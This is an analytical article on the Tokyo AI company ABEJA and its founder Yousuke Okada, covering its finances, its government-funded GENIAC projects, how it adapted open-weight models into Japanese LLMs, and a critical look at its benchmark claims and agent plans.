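# ABEJA and Yousuke Okada: a Tokyo AI company and its Japanese language models

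## The company, its founder and the government programme behind its models

ABEJA, Inc. is a Tokyo company that installs artificial intelligence in the core operations of other firms. Yousuke Okada founded it in September 2012 and still runs it as chief executive. Its shares have traded on the Growth market of the Tokyo Stock Exchange since June 2023, and it had 133 employees in August 2025. It also develops Japanese-language AI models, and the Japanese government has selected it for all four rounds of GENIAC, a programme that helps pay for such work.

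Most of the public record on ABEJA comes from the company itself or from the agencies that fund it. The most reliable sources are the filings that ABEJA must make as a listed company.

### What ABEJA sells

ABEJA's main product is the ABEJA Platform, software on which clients store data, connect AI models to it and run the resulting applications. In its annual securities report for the year to August 2025, *有価証券報告書* (2025), the company compares itself to a contract manufacturer in electronics. The client explains what it needs, ABEJA assembles a production line from ready-made parts, and the two run the line together. ABEJA says it has helped more than 300 companies adopt AI. It focuses mainly on what it calls mission-critical work, meaning core business processes in which errors have serious consequences.

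Most of ABEJA's sales come from project work. Consulting, building systems on the Platform and training clients' staff earned 2,747 million yen that year, or 76.6% of sales, mostly under one-off contracts. The remaining 23.4% was recurring income from operating finished systems, including pipe-corrosion checks in industrial plants, support for insurance underwriting, and a retail service that uses shop cameras to trace customers' paths and estimate their age and sex. So although its product is called a platform, ABEJA makes its money more like a consultancy or systems integrator than a software seller. In its *決算説明資料* (2025), the results presentation for the same year, ABEJA counts 91.8% of sales as related to the Platform, but that figure includes the project work.

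To get AI into such processes early, ABEJA uses a design called human in the loop, in which people check or complete an AI system's work while it is in use. Many corporate AI projects never get past the trial stage, because nobody can guarantee accuracy in advance and each further trial costs money. ABEJA proposes to skip the trial. Employees first do their usual work on the Platform, which records how they do it. The AI then uses those records to assist them. Later it does the work itself under human supervision, and in the last stage it also improves the whole process, with people still sharing in the important decisions. ABEJA illustrates this with the pipe inspections, where people make up for the system's weakness while it has little data to learn from. The example does not include a measurement of how well the method works.

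### From shop cameras to language models

Okada started the company because of deep learning, which means training neural networks with many layers. In 2012 a University of Toronto group had used it to win an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. That result led to ABEJA's early business, including the camera service for shops, which it released in October 2015. Nvidia, the American chip maker, became a shareholder and technical partner in May 2017, and the Platform became generally available in February 2018. According to a timeline that ABEJA filed with the stock exchange, the company raised money from Google and began research on large language models in December 2018.

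A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text. Training adjusts the model's parameters, often many billions of numbers, which store what it has learned. Some developers keep the parameters private and sell access to the model over the internet. Others publish them as open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further. Open-weight models are important to a company of ABEJA's size because it can start from one that somebody else paid to train. They also matter to clients with confidential data, who can run them on their own machines. ABEJA says confidentiality is one reason such clients find general-purpose cloud models hard to use.

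Kyo Hattori, the data scientist who leads ABEJA's model development, says in GENIAC's *Challengers Taking on Generative AI to Shape the Future* (2026) that the company had built models comparable in size to OpenAI's GPT-3 before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. ABEJA dates its commercial LLM service to March 2023 in a press release and in the timeline, but its annual report puts the release of the "ABEJA LLM Series" in May. By either date, the company was selling an LLM product when it listed on 13 June 2023.

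ABEJA opened subsidiaries in Singapore in 2017 and the United States in 2019, but liquidated both in 2021. ABEJA (2026) announced that its board had resolved on 26 August to set up a new, wholly owned subsidiary in Singapore.

### Okada and the people around him

Okada was 23 or 24 when he founded ABEJA. According to ABEJA's *Company* page, he was born in Nagoya in 1988, began programming at ten, specialised in computer graphics at high school and won an education minister's award for it. He later presented at international graphics conferences and worked at an IT start-up before starting the company.

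He has since become a regular adviser to the Japanese government on AI. He has sat on expert committees of the economy ministry, the communications ministry and the Cabinet Office, on subjects such as contracts for AI and data, the use of camera images, and intellectual property. He also belongs to the Agency for Cultural Affairs' network on AI and copyright. Some of these subjects, most obviously camera images, directly concern his own business. In 2017 he joined the board of the Japan Deep Learning Association, which ABEJA had helped set up, and he chairs its study group on AI data and personal information. He wrote *How to Implement AI in Business* and co-wrote the official textbook for a deep-learning exam.

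At the end of August 2025, Okada held 13.1% of ABEJA's shares. The company lists its dependence on him as a business risk and rates the likelihood of trouble as low and the effect as medium.

Three other executives sat on the board in November 2025:

- Motohiro Koma, the chief operating officer, worked on search engines and data at Yahoo Japan and joined in 2020. Like Okada, he holds the title of representative director, which carries the power to sign for the company.
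- Kazuki Hanabusa, the chief financial officer, is an accountant who came from the brokerage Nomura Securities by way of IRIDGE, a company he helped to list.
- Naoki Tonogi, the chief strategy officer, joined in 2013 and once ran the first Singapore subsidiary.

The board also had three outside directors. Kunihiro Tanaka founded and heads Sakura Internet, a Japanese hosting and cloud company. Hitoshi Matono runs digital strategy at the insurance group SOMPO Holdings, and Koji Asano heads the software firm Knowledge Work. Okada and Hanabusa still held their posts in June 2026.

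ABEJA's technical advisers include Yutaka Matsuo, a University of Tokyo professor who has been president of the Japan Deep Learning Association since 2017. On 3 August 2026 ABEJA announced that Takeo Kanade, a Carnegie Mellon University professor known for his work on computer vision and robotics, had become a special adviser. An outside committee advises the company on ethics.

### Sales, and where they come from

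In the year to August 2025, ABEJA had sales of 3,585 million yen, up 29.6% from the year before, and an operating profit of 446 million yen. Sales had been flat the previous year, at 2,766 million yen. The company attributes the growth to LLM projects, whose share of sales rose from "over 20%" to "over 50%". If "over 20%" means less than 30%, sales from the rest of the business fell, and LLM projects accounted for all of the growth. ABEJA decides which projects count as LLM work, so these shares are a rough guide.

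Two customers with seats on the board provided 30% of those sales. Sakura Internet, Tanaka's company, accounted for 615 million yen, or 17.2%, and SOMPO Holdings for 462 million, or 12.9%. Both are also shareholders, and a SOMPO subsidiary is the largest, with 17.4% of the votes. A year earlier, Sakura Internet had been below the 10% reporting threshold, so it supplied at least two-fifths of the year's growth. ABEJA says it handles these dealings under its rules for related parties and intends to reduce its dependence on both companies. Because these customers are insiders, ABEJA's sales growth is weaker evidence of demand in the open market than it appears.

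Growth continued into the next financial year. ABEJA reported that sales rose 30.0% to 2,351 million yen in the six months to February 2026, with an operating profit of 384 million. It raised its sales forecast for the year to August 2026 from 4,400 million yen to 4,500 million. It again pointed to demand for LLMs, but its half-year summary gave no new figure for their share of sales. The *ABEJA,Inc* page on Envalith, a financial data site, lists nine-month sales of 3,369 million yen and a forecast raised again, to 4,550 million. It also lists full-year sales of 4,577 million, but the operating profit beside them is identical to the forecast, so that column may contain estimates.

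### How GENIAC works

Japan's economy ministry, METI, set up GENIAC (Generative AI Accelerator Challenge) to strengthen the country's ability to develop generative AI. NEDO, the public research funding agency, runs the grant competitions, which formally belong to a larger programme on communication systems beyond 5G.

Participants mainly receive computing power. Training an LLM takes large numbers of specialised chips, which cloud companies including Google and Microsoft supplied in the first round. According to GENIAC's *Event Report* (2024), Mana Murakami of Nvidia described data and shared knowledge as the programme's other two pillars. Hattori values the shared knowledge because participants can see where other developers get stuck and how they solve the problem.

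The grant pays for computing, but the money can arrive late. In the year to August 2024, ABEJA's operations used 760 million yen in cash, and the company explained that it had booked grant money it had not yet received. It collected that money the following winter. A developer therefore needs enough cash to operate until the grant arrives. ABEJA had enough, having started that year with 3,541 million yen, much of it raised around the listing.

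In return, participants work to a deadline of about six months, present their results and publish part of what they have made. According to METI's summaries of the first-round projects, ABEJA promised to publish models, source code and development know-how. Turing, a self-driving company, offered only some of its models, and Sakana AI limited its source code to what others would need to use its models. To earn money from what it gave away, ABEJA planned to follow the example of Red Hat, which distributes free software and charges for support.

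ABEJA's four selections are these:

- **February 2024.** The project ran until August 2024. Its aim was a general Japanese LLM that could serve as the basis for specialised ones, together with better retrieval-augmented generation (having a model look up documents and answer from them) and better AI agents (models that plan steps and use software tools to carry out a task). ABEJA planned to receive 700 million yen, mainly for computing.
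- **October 2024.** The project ran until April 2025 and aimed to make models smaller, so that specialised versions would cost less to run. ABEJA again described the grant as mainly for computing, without giving an amount.
- **July 2025.** From August 2025 to February 2026 ABEJA worked on a model that handles long documents and runs on a client's own machines, and on agents built with it.
- **June 2026.** With the used-car company IDOM, ABEJA is to build an agent for vehicle repair. ABEJA told the stock exchange on 4 June that it expected only a slight effect on that year's results.

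The 700 million yen was for the first award only, not the whole programme. It was a planned figure, but the accounts suggest that the actual payment was close to it, since ABEJA's receivables fell by 684 million yen when it collected the grant money it was owed.

Hattori told GENIAC that ABEJA applied because LLM research needs heavy investment, and a company around the time of its listing cannot easily pay for work that may not bring in revenue soon. The planned grant was about a quarter of ABEJA's sales in the year to August 2024 and nearly two and a half times its pre-tax profit of 287 million yen. New shareholders would probably not have accepted a loss on that scale for research one year after buying in.

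He also argues that a single round teaches a company too little. Some problems appear only after a team has built a model, and some things that ABEJA could not do in the first round had become feasible by the third. ABEJA reports that publishing the good test scores of its small second-round model, which was developed with state funding, also helped it win projects.

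## How the language models were built and how they scored

ABEJA published Japanese language models before GENIAC began. One, with 2.7 billion parameters, was last updated in April 2023 on Hugging Face, the site where most developers share open-weight models. It uses GPT-NeoX, an open design from the research group EleutherAI. On a 2025 version of ABEJA's Hugging Face list, this model had about 4,780 recent downloads, more than any of the larger ones ABEJA later made with state support.

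For those larger models, ABEJA instead used continued pretraining, which meant taking foreign open-weight models and training them further on new text, most of it Japanese.

### Round one: Mixtral

In the first GENIAC round, ABEJA started from Mixtral 8x7B, which the French company Mistral AI had released at the end of 2023. An ordinary model uses all its parameters to process each token, a unit of text that is often a word or part of a word. Mixtral is a mixture of experts, so each of its layers contains eight smaller networks, the "experts", and a router that picks two of them for each token. It has about 47 billion parameters but uses only about 13 billion at a time, so it needs as much memory as a large model but runs at roughly the speed of a small one. Its quality usually falls between those of a small and a large ordinary model. In the National Institute of Informatics' *Release of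 LLM-jp-3 MoE Series*, a model with 9.2 billion parameters, 2.9 billion of them active, performed about as well as an ordinary model with 7.2 billion.

Mixtral's vocabulary suited European languages and split Japanese into many short pieces. ABEJA therefore added Japanese tokens, a step known as vocabulary extension. Nakanishi (2024), in *Megatron-LMとGKEで作るMixtral 8x7Bの継続事前学習*, ABEJA's progress report to other GENIAC participants, gives figures that show the effect. The same collection of Japanese web pages took about 400 billion tokens before the extension and about 260 billion after it:

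$$\frac{400-260}{400} = 35\%\ \text{fewer tokens}$$

A model writes one token at a time, so a Japanese answer now takes about a third fewer steps. The model can also read about one and a half times as much Japanese at once. But it needs a lot of training to learn to use the new tokens. In *大規模言語モデルの日本語能力の効率的な強化*, Mizuki, Iida and colleagues (2024) tested vocabulary extension on Meta's Llama 2 and found that it did no harm except in summarising.

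ABEJA says it trained on 450 billion tokens, counted with the new vocabulary. The ratio of Japanese to English to computer code was about 3 to 1.3 to 0.4. Developers usually include English and code so that the model keeps its existing abilities. The listed sources are 260 billion tokens of Japanese web text from 2019 to 2023, 30 billion of Japanese text that ABEJA collected itself, and 126 billion of English and code. These add up to 416 billion, which is 34 billion less than the stated total.

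ABEJA had to rewrite Mixtral for Megatron-LM, Nvidia's software for training on many chips at once. The rewrite included the load-balancing term, which stops the router from sending most tokens to a few experts. Nakanishi believed nobody had done this in Megatron-LM before. Megatron-LM stores parts of the model in a different order from the original format, so a mistake in the conversion would have scrambled the model. To check, the team converted the model to the new format and back and compared the parameters. It also fed both versions the same input and compared the first layer's outputs.

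Training then broke down. The loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token, fell at first and then rose steadily, and more and more of its values came out as "not a number", meaning an undefined result. The same code worked when the team trained a model from scratch, so the engineers suspected their settings and tried many combinations. They solved the problem by changing the number format from fp16 to bf16. Both formats use 16 bits per number, but fp16 cannot represent anything above about 65,500, while bf16 covers a far wider range with less precision. Some values inside the model had probably grown too large for fp16. Nakanishi told later participants that breakdowns had kept ABEJA busy during training.

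ABEJA then merged models derived from this work into one with about 100 billion parameters. NEDO's *LLMの社会実装に向けた特化型モデルの元となる汎化的LLMに関する研究開発・事業成果概要* reports that the new models were more accurate than Swallow-70b-instruct-hf, which it describes as the best Japanese LLM of the time. They led by more than 10% on a retrieval test ABEJA designed. ABEJA also trained a model to make function calls (structured requests that other software can carry out) in Japanese. Okada described the result to GENIAC as a system that combines cheap custom models with accurate retrieval, so clients don't have to choose between quality and cost.

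The comparison with Swallow is weak evidence. NEDO's summary does not give the scores behind the general claim, and ABEJA's list on Hugging Face shows 47-billion-parameter models from this round but not the merged one, so outsiders cannot easily repeat the test. Swallow-70B was also old by the time ABEJA's project ended. *継続事前学習による推論型大規模言語モデルの構築* (Okazaki, 2026) dates the Llama 2 version of Swallow to December 2023, eight months earlier. Newer open models, including Llama 3, came out while ABEJA was still training. The Swallow team had also adapted Mixtral itself and released the result in March 2024 (Swallow LLM, *Swallow (Mistral)*, 2024).

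### Round two: smaller models from Qwen

For the second round, ABEJA switched to Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba Cloud. In *Qwen2.5-32B/7Bの日本語継続事前学習*, Otani, Hattori and colleagues (2025) report training the 32-billion-parameter version on about 100 billion tokens of Japanese and English, less than a quarter of the amount used for Mixtral.

Continued pretraining on ordinary text tends to make a model worse at following instructions. The usual remedy is another round of training on example conversations. ABEJA used ChatVector instead, which takes only arithmetic:

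$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{Japanese}} + \lambda\,(\theta_{\text{Instruct}} - \theta_{\text{Base}})$$

Here θ stands for all the parameters of a model. "Base" is the original model after pretraining, and "Instruct" is the same model after its developer taught it to follow instructions. The difference between them is the ChatVector. If a parameter is 0.50 in Base and 0.53 in Instruct, the method adds 0.03 to the same parameter in the Japanese model. Nakashima, Nozaki and colleagues explain in *日本語を主とした日・英・中トリリンガル 700億パラメータモデルの構築* that the factor λ sets the strength of the addition. In their work at Ricoh, further pretraining improved the model's Japanese only a little, because the starting model had already had such training. Fine-tuning and merging then made it much better at following instructions.

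To build its 7-billion-parameter model, ABEJA subtracted the weights of Qwen2.5-7B from those of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, according to the hosting service Featherless AI in *abeja/ABEJA-Qwen2.5-7b-Japanese-v0.1* (2025). Featherless AI also says the Japanese training started from the Instruct version. If it did, the Japanese model already contained much of that difference, and ABEJA in effect added it a second time.

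ABEJA trained the 7B model by distillation, meaning that it learned to imitate a larger model, ABEJA's 32B. Featherless contrasts this with ordinary continued pretraining, but the summary by Otani and colleagues describes continued pretraining for both sizes. The two accounts may refer to different versions.

ABEJA's third model writes out its reasoning before it answers, as does QwQ-32B, a model of the same size that Alibaba had already trained. According to *abeja/ABEJA-QwQ32b-Reasoning-Japanese-v1.0* (2025), ABEJA added a ChatVector from QwQ-32B to its Japanese 32B model and then trained the result further. The page doesn't identify the model ABEJA subtracted from QwQ-32B to make the ChatVector. Subtracting the Instruct version would mainly isolate the reasoning skill, while subtracting the base version would also add instruction-following again. ABEJA advises users not to give the model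 a system prompt, which is inconvenient for its business clients because businesses normally use these standing instructions to set an assistant's role.

Other companies were doing similar work. The Tokyo company rinna published a Japanese version of Qwen2.5-32B in February 2025, after training it on only 18 billion tokens, according to *rinna/qwen2.5-bakeneko-32b* (2025). It also released *QwQ Bakeneko 32B*, a reasoning model built from QwQ.

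### The scores

ABEJA relied mainly on two tests. MT-Bench Japanese has 80 two-part questions on subjects such as writing, mathematics, coding and role-play, and another language model grades the answers out of 10. ELYZA-tasks-100 has 100 varied Japanese tasks from the Tokyo company ELYZA, marked out of 5 by people or, more often, by a language model. Both tests help judge whether a model gives fluent, helpful answers, but not whether it can be trusted with the core business processes that ABEJA targets.

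The 32B model scored 8.294 on MT-Bench Japanese and 4.37 on ELYZA-tasks-100. Otani and colleagues found it better overall on the benchmarks than Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an unadapted model from the same family with more than twice as many parameters. ABEJA reported to NEDO that its reasoning model scored 8.669 on MT-Bench Japanese, against a target of 8.278. That target was easy to reach, since ABEJA built the reasoning model from the 32B model, which had already scored higher.

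The best outside check comes from a competitor, Shisa AI. Its *shisa-v2-qwen2.5-32b* presents a model built on the same Qwen base and compares it with ABEJA's 32B model and plain Qwen. A panel of language models graded the conversation tests. Higher scores are better in every row.

| Test | ABEJA 32B | Plain Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Shisa 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench Japanese | 8.78 | 8.64 | 8.88 |
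| ELYZA-tasks-100 (rescaled to 10) | 8.65 | 8.59 | 8.59 |
| Rakuda (questions about Japan) | 9.07 | 8.61 | 9.04 |
| Japanese–English translation | 6.20 | 5.01 | 7.07 |
| Japanese role-play | 4.12 | 4.58 | 4.71 |
| Following instructions specific to Japanese | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| LiveBench (general, English) | 46.2 | 49.7 | 49.9 |

Training on an extra 100 billion tokens made little difference on the two tests that ABEJA had chosen. The model clearly improved in translation and on questions about Japan, but got worse at role-play, at following Japanese instructions and on the English test. Shisa AI has an interest in the outcome and designed the translation, role-play and instruction tests. Its table still places ABEJA's model above Shisa AI's own on ELYZA-tasks-100 and Rakuda, so the results do not look rigged.

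Shisa AI skipped vocabulary extension and continued pretraining because newer open models already handled Japanese much better than earlier ones. It trained on roughly 535 million tokens of example conversations and preferences, about 1/200 of what ABEJA used, and got similar or better results on most of these tests. For a model like Qwen2.5, training on good examples seems to have been more efficient than training on large amounts of Japanese web text.

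Otani and colleagues also report that the models sometimes put Chinese into their Japanese answers, a fault that can be missed in an average score. They suspect the cause is the ChatVector or the data Alibaba used to train the original model. The training data is a plausible cause, because Shisa AI also recommends settings to keep words from other languages out of its models' output. For a company that wants to use a model for customer service or insurance paperwork, an occasional Chinese word may matter more than a difference of a tenth of a point on MT-Bench.

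### Did ABEJA pass GPT-4?

On 27 January 2025 ABEJA announced that its 32B model had surpassed OpenAI's GPT-4 on several general language measures. On 17 April it announced that the reasoning model had surpassed GPT-4o and others, and that the 7B model was the best of its size. In its report to NEDO, ABEJA wrote that the reasoning model had also beaten OpenAI's o1-preview, and that the 7B model had also beaten GPT-3.5 Turbo.

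These claims are believable for the tests ABEJA chose, but they do not show that its models were better overall. GPT-4 was almost two years old in January 2025. Test scores also depend heavily on the grader and the settings. For example, ABEJA's 32B model scored 8.294 on MT-Bench Japanese when ABEJA tested it and 8.78 when Shisa AI did. GPT-4o scored 7.29 when the National Institute of Informatics tested its later LLM-jp-4 models, but that score is not directly comparable with ABEJA's 8.669.

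An independent leaderboard would avoid this problem by testing all models the same way. Swallow LLM, the academic project behind the Swallow models, runs one. It added results for GPT-4 in April 2025 and for Qwen2.5-32B in June, but its May and June updates included no ABEJA models, so they cannot be used to check the claim directly.

ABEJA cites two outside rankings of the 32B model. In March 2025, a Nikkei ranking placed it first among Japanese models and 16th worldwide. It also came first among models under 50 billion parameters on the Nejumi leaderboard, which the American company Weights & Biases runs. These results support the claim that in early 2025 ABEJA had one of the better Japanese models that clients could run on their own machines, which is a narrower claim than the headlines made. Newer models have long since overtaken ABEJA's model, GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

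### Adapting a model or starting from nothing

Other GENIAC participants trained their models from scratch. Preferred Elements, part of the Tokyo AI company Preferred Networks, trained a 100-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens. The University of Tokyo built Tanuki, whose larger version has 47 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, the same as Mixtral. *日本語での対話・作文性能に力点を置いた大規模言語モデルの開発* (Nishizawa, Hatakeyama and colleagues, 2025) reports that in early 2024 the best models were closed and few open ones were good at Japanese.

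The main argument for adapting an existing model is that it costs less. The adapted model also keeps knowledge that the original learned from English text. Fujii, Nakamura and colleagues (2024) estimate in *継続事前学習による日本語に強い大規模言語モデルの構築* that the web has about nine times as many English pages as Japanese ones. They adapted Llama 2 at three sizes and found that its Japanese improved at each size and kept improving with more data. The adapted models also beat Japanese models trained from scratch, at lower cost. *Developing “Llama-3-ELYZA-JP-120B” Using Depth Up-Scaling* (Hirakawa, 2025) describes a similar approach by ELYZA, which enlarged Llama 3 to 120 billion parameters in GENIAC.

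Building a model from scratch gives the developer control over the training data and independence from foreign companies, which may change their licences or stop releasing models. It also teaches more people how to build one. The University of Tokyo organised about 200 graduates of its LLM course into seven competing teams, and the winners built the larger model. NEDO reports that this model scored 76 on JGLUE, a test of Japanese comprehension, which is higher than GPT-3.5 Turbo's score. A third argument is cultural. ABCI's *世界最大級の高品質な日本語データを用いた日本文化、アイデンティティーに忠実なLLMの構築* describes a state institute's 208-billion-parameter model meant to be faithful to Japanese culture and identity.

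Models trained from scratch have also improved. The National Institute of Informatics trained LLM-jp-4 on about 11.7 trillion tokens, more than a hundred times the amount ABEJA added to Qwen, and the best version scored 7.82 on the test where GPT-4o scored 7.29. But even an expensive model can soon be matched by a much smaller one. The *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025) reports that Preferred Networks' new 8-billion-parameter model performed about as well as the company's earlier 100-billion-parameter model.

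Adapting existing models was the sensible choice for a company of ABEJA's size. It could not have paid to train on trillions of tokens, and its clients want a working system more than a model of purely Japanese origin. It is less clear whether ABEJA still needs to train general models at all, since free ones are now good at Japanese before any adaptation. In June 2026 it added Nvidia's Nemotron 3 to its Platform. Hattori argued in his interview with GENIAC that building models teaches a company when to build one and when another method would work better. That is a reasonable case for the research, though benchmark scores cannot measure whether ABEJA's judgement has improved.

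### The medical models of 2026

ABEJA has also taken part in a medical LLM project, which NEDO funded under a separate programme on AI safety. NEDO's *2025年度「ＡＩの安全性確保に関する研究開発・検証等の推進事業／日本語版医療特化型LLMの社会実装に向けた安全性検証・実証」実施予定先一覧* lists Sakura Internet as the project leader. Sakura Internet's partners are ABEJA, the University of Tokyo, the Institute of Science Tokyo, Kyushu University, the research institute RIKEN, two medical universities and the biotechnology company Healios.

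The partners announced their results on 28 May 2026. According to Sakura Internet's *医療現場の事務作業を支援する高性能な日本語LLMを開発しました* (2026), their best model answered 90.8% of questions correctly on a test made from past specialist medical exams, compared with 91.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 93.3% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

All three figures come from tests in which the models could consult reference documents. Without the documents, the project's model scored 83.5%, while the commercial models scored between 90.6% and 92.5%. The extra medical training raised its score by only 1.6 points, and the documents added another 7.3. Training helped more on a test of Japanese treatment guidelines, where the model's score rose by 10.8 points to 63.7%, still below the commercial models. Another model in the project scored 7.7 points lower on that test after training.

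The University of Tokyo and the Institute of Science Tokyo built the models in the table, so these scores are not evidence of ABEJA's skill at training. The same applies to an earlier medical model that the University of Tokyo worked on with ABEJA and others. It scored 93.3% on the 2025 medical licensing exam, according to the university's *東京大学 松尾・岩澤研究室、医療現場の DXの実現を目指し日本語版医療特化型 LLMを開発し、対話型 AIサービスを公開*.

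For safety, the partners developed a way to measure how much patient information a model memorises and a tool that automatically masks such information. They also wrote more than 50,000 test items for conversations and made about 6,000 attempts to provoke harmful output. A model passed only if every attempt failed. Sakura Internet reports that medical training left the models about as safe as before, and that the choice of the original model had a large effect on safety.

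The partners also tried the models on paperwork. An LLM sorted stroke cases for a register with 92.2% accuracy, compared with 94% to 95% for people. Nine specialists gave its draft discharge summaries an average of 4.748 out of 5, which was 0.06 lower than the average for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. These were feasibility tests, and doctors and other medical staff are to make all final decisions. The University of Tokyo's *東京大学 松尾・岩澤研究室、医療業務支援向け日本語 LLMおよび安全性検証ツール群を公開* (2026) records that the university released five of the models and two of the safety tools after the May announcement. Other researchers can now repeat some of the tests.

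## Agents, robots and defence work: what is known of use in practice

ABEJA used the third GENIAC round to turn its language models into agents. At the round's opening event in July 2025, which GENIAC (2025) reported, Hattori described the goal as autonomous agents that could support mission-critical operations. An agent is harder to get right than a chatbot because it carries out many steps in a row. If it gets each step right 98% of the time, and its mistakes are independent of each other, it finishes a 20-step task without an error only about two times in three:

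$$0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$$

### An agent for a client's own machines

According to NEDO's *ポスト５Ｇ情報通信システム基盤強化研究開発事業／競争力ある生成AI基盤モデルの開発*, the plan was to take a language model with at most a few tens of billions of parameters and train it further in planning, tool use and handling long inputs. Planning means breaking a complex task into steps and carrying them out in order. Tool use means choosing the right software function or source of information, using it, and reconsidering once the result comes back. An agent needs to handle long inputs because several documents, a long conversation and its own earlier reasoning all add to the text it must read.

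The model had to be small enough to run on clients' own machines. At two bytes per parameter, a 32-billion-parameter model like ABEJA's earlier ones needs 64 gigabytes of memory, which fits on one or two data-centre chips. Long inputs need additional memory.

ABEJA was then to build agents on the model and test them at one company, using that company's data. It planned to publish the general model and its know-how, but not the version trained on company data. This means outsiders can't test the model trained for the actual job.

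On 27 March 2026 ABEJA announced that it had built an LLM and agents for mission-critical work and had confirmed that they might be usable for specific business tasks. It was claiming feasibility, not regular use. By June it sounded more confident, telling the stock exchange that the first three rounds had given it the technical basis for using LLMs in mission-critical work with high accuracy and security.

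NEDO's summary of the plan gives no numerical target for that accuracy. Some other participants in the same round set one. Nishika, which makes software for writing up meetings, aimed for a model that followed the requested format at least 80% of the time. Airion, which was developing a model to write control programs for factory machines, promised to measure and publish how much working time it saved engineers. A figure like Airion's would be more useful to a prospective ABEJA client than another MT-Bench score.

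### The car-repair agent

In the fourth-round project, which runs from July 2026 to January 2027, ABEJA is building an agent to help mechanics at IDOM find the cause of a fault and look up inspection procedures. IDOM sells used cars through about 498 shops, many under the Gulliver brand. Mechanics are in short supply in Japan. ABEJA cites government figures showing that the ratio of job openings to applicants is about four times the average for all occupations, and that the average mechanic is 47.2 years old. Electric cars and driver-assistance systems have also made repairs harder, so the difficult work falls to a few experienced mechanics, many of whom will soon retire.

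According to the fourth-round edition of NEDO's *ポスト５Ｇ情報通信システム基盤強化研究開発事業／競争力ある生成AI基盤モデルの開発*, ABEJA will start from an open model with at most 30 billion active parameters. It will continue pretraining the model on unpublished repair records and know-how collected from mechanics, then train it to follow instructions. ABEJA will also use an LLM to write many fault-diagnosis scenarios based on IDOM's repair records and inspection standards. Generating training examples this way takes little effort, but any mistakes in the scenarios may end up in the agent.

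The finished agent should search manuals and past cases by itself, narrow down possible causes step by step, and give grounds for its answer. It will run on machines inside the shops, so technical data will stay there and the agent will work without a network connection.

One measure in NEDO's summary is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

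Here N is the number of tokens in a test text, and p is the probability that the model gave to each correct token. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice between eight equally likely tokens. A lower value on repair texts would show that the model had learned mechanics' vocabulary and usual procedures, but not that it could find the right fault. A fluent but wrong answer about brakes could be dangerous.

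ABEJA also plans to install the agent in real shops, assess its convenience and stability, and check whether mechanics' feedback makes the answers more accurate. The most useful result would be a comparison of how often mechanics find the right fault with and without the agent. Another participant, the driverless-taxi developer newmo, plans to measure practical performance by counting how often a person has to intervene, how many trips its cars complete and how often they brake suddenly.

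### Okada's arithmetic

On 3 April 2026 Okada spoke to the working group on AI and semiconductors of the Japan Growth Strategy Council, a government body. In Okada's *AI分野における個別論点補足資料* (2026), the slides for that meeting, he argues that companies gain little by adding ready-made online software to isolated parts of their business. He compares such software with a "vertical" AI agent, meaning one built for a particular industry. The software covers 3% of a firm's processes and improves them by 80%, while the agent covers 60% and improves them by 20%:

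$$0.03 \times 0.80 = 2.4\% \qquad\qquad 0.60 \times 0.20 = 12\%$$

The arithmetic is correct, and on these figures the agent gains five times as much. But the figures are illustrations, not measurements.

The calculation assumes that all processes cost the same. If the 3% of processes that the software handles accounted for 15% of the firm's costs, the software would also save 12%. This is quite possible, because companies have good reason to automate their most expensive work first. A company could also match the agent's savings by buying five products like the one in Okada's example. Okada answers that connecting many separate tools costs money and makes it harder to improve the business as a whole. That is a fair point, but his comparison leaves out the cost of building the agent and checking its work.

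Okada's boldest assumption is that an agent can reach 60% of a firm's processes, but his argument needs far less. With a 20% improvement, an agent that covered 12% of processes would match the single software product, and Okada expects the improvement to grow as AI advances. So he is right that a modest gain across much of a business can be worth more than a large gain in a small part of it. This doesn't show that anyone can build the agent he describes. ABEJA's repair agent covers fault diagnosis and inspection at a company that mainly trades in used cars, which is much closer to the 3% in his example than to the 60%.

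### Handing work over by stages

To widen coverage, Okada proposes first redesigning the work on the assumption that AI or robots will do most of it. He calls this "protocolisation", which means writing down how people do a job, including what experienced staff know but have never recorded, in a form that a machine can use. His example is cleaning a toilet, which can be done in countless ways, so someone must first define one. He also suggests game-like incentives to get employees to enter the necessary data.

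ABEJA's "human in the loop" approach hands work over from employees to AI in stages. Okada contrasts it with a company that runs four trials in a row before putting anything into service. ABEJA calls its alternative "Zero PoC", after "proof of concept", the usual name for such a trial. The client gets some use from the system early on, and the AI learns from real cases instead of a sample prepared for a test.

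The method also helps ABEJA agree with the client on who is responsible for what after the system goes live, a problem that Hattori described to GENIAC. Responsibility is fairly clear as long as an employee approves each result.

But checking takes time. Suppose an employee needs 20 minutes to handle a case without AI and 5 minutes to check an AI draft, and has to redo one draft in five. The average case then takes 5 + 0.2 × 20 = 9 minutes, less than half the original time. If checking takes 16 minutes, the AI saves no time. People also tend to check less carefully when a system is nearly always right, so supervision may be weakest just when the AI seems ready to take over.

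Somebody must also decide when the AI is ready for the next stage, which requires the same accuracy measurements that a trial would have provided. "Zero PoC" therefore moves the testing into daily work. This is reasonable for paperwork that an employee can correct before it has any effect, but much riskier for a moving vehicle.

On 17 September 2026 ABEJA announced an advanced version, "Triple Human in the Loop", and said it had applied for a patent. The company says the new version makes AI safer and lets it keep improving in mission-critical work. The patent application is not evidence that the method works, since even a granted patent would show only that the patent office considered it new and inventive enough. Japan normally publishes applications 18 months after filing, so this one may not be public until about early 2028.

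### Systems that clients use

The clearest evidence that clients use ABEJA's systems is that they keep paying for them. From September to November 2025, ABEJA's income from operating finished systems rose 46.5% from a year earlier, to 275 million yen, according to Tetsu Nakanishi's *企業調査レポート ABEJA* (2026), an investment report that relies heavily on company material. Nakanishi takes the increase as a sign that projects are turning into systems in regular use, which is plausible, since few clients would keep paying to run a system they had abandoned.

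It is unclear from the same figures how many LLM systems clients use every day. LLM work made up about 80% of all sales in that quarter, but that share includes one-off projects, and the operating income includes older services such as the shop cameras.

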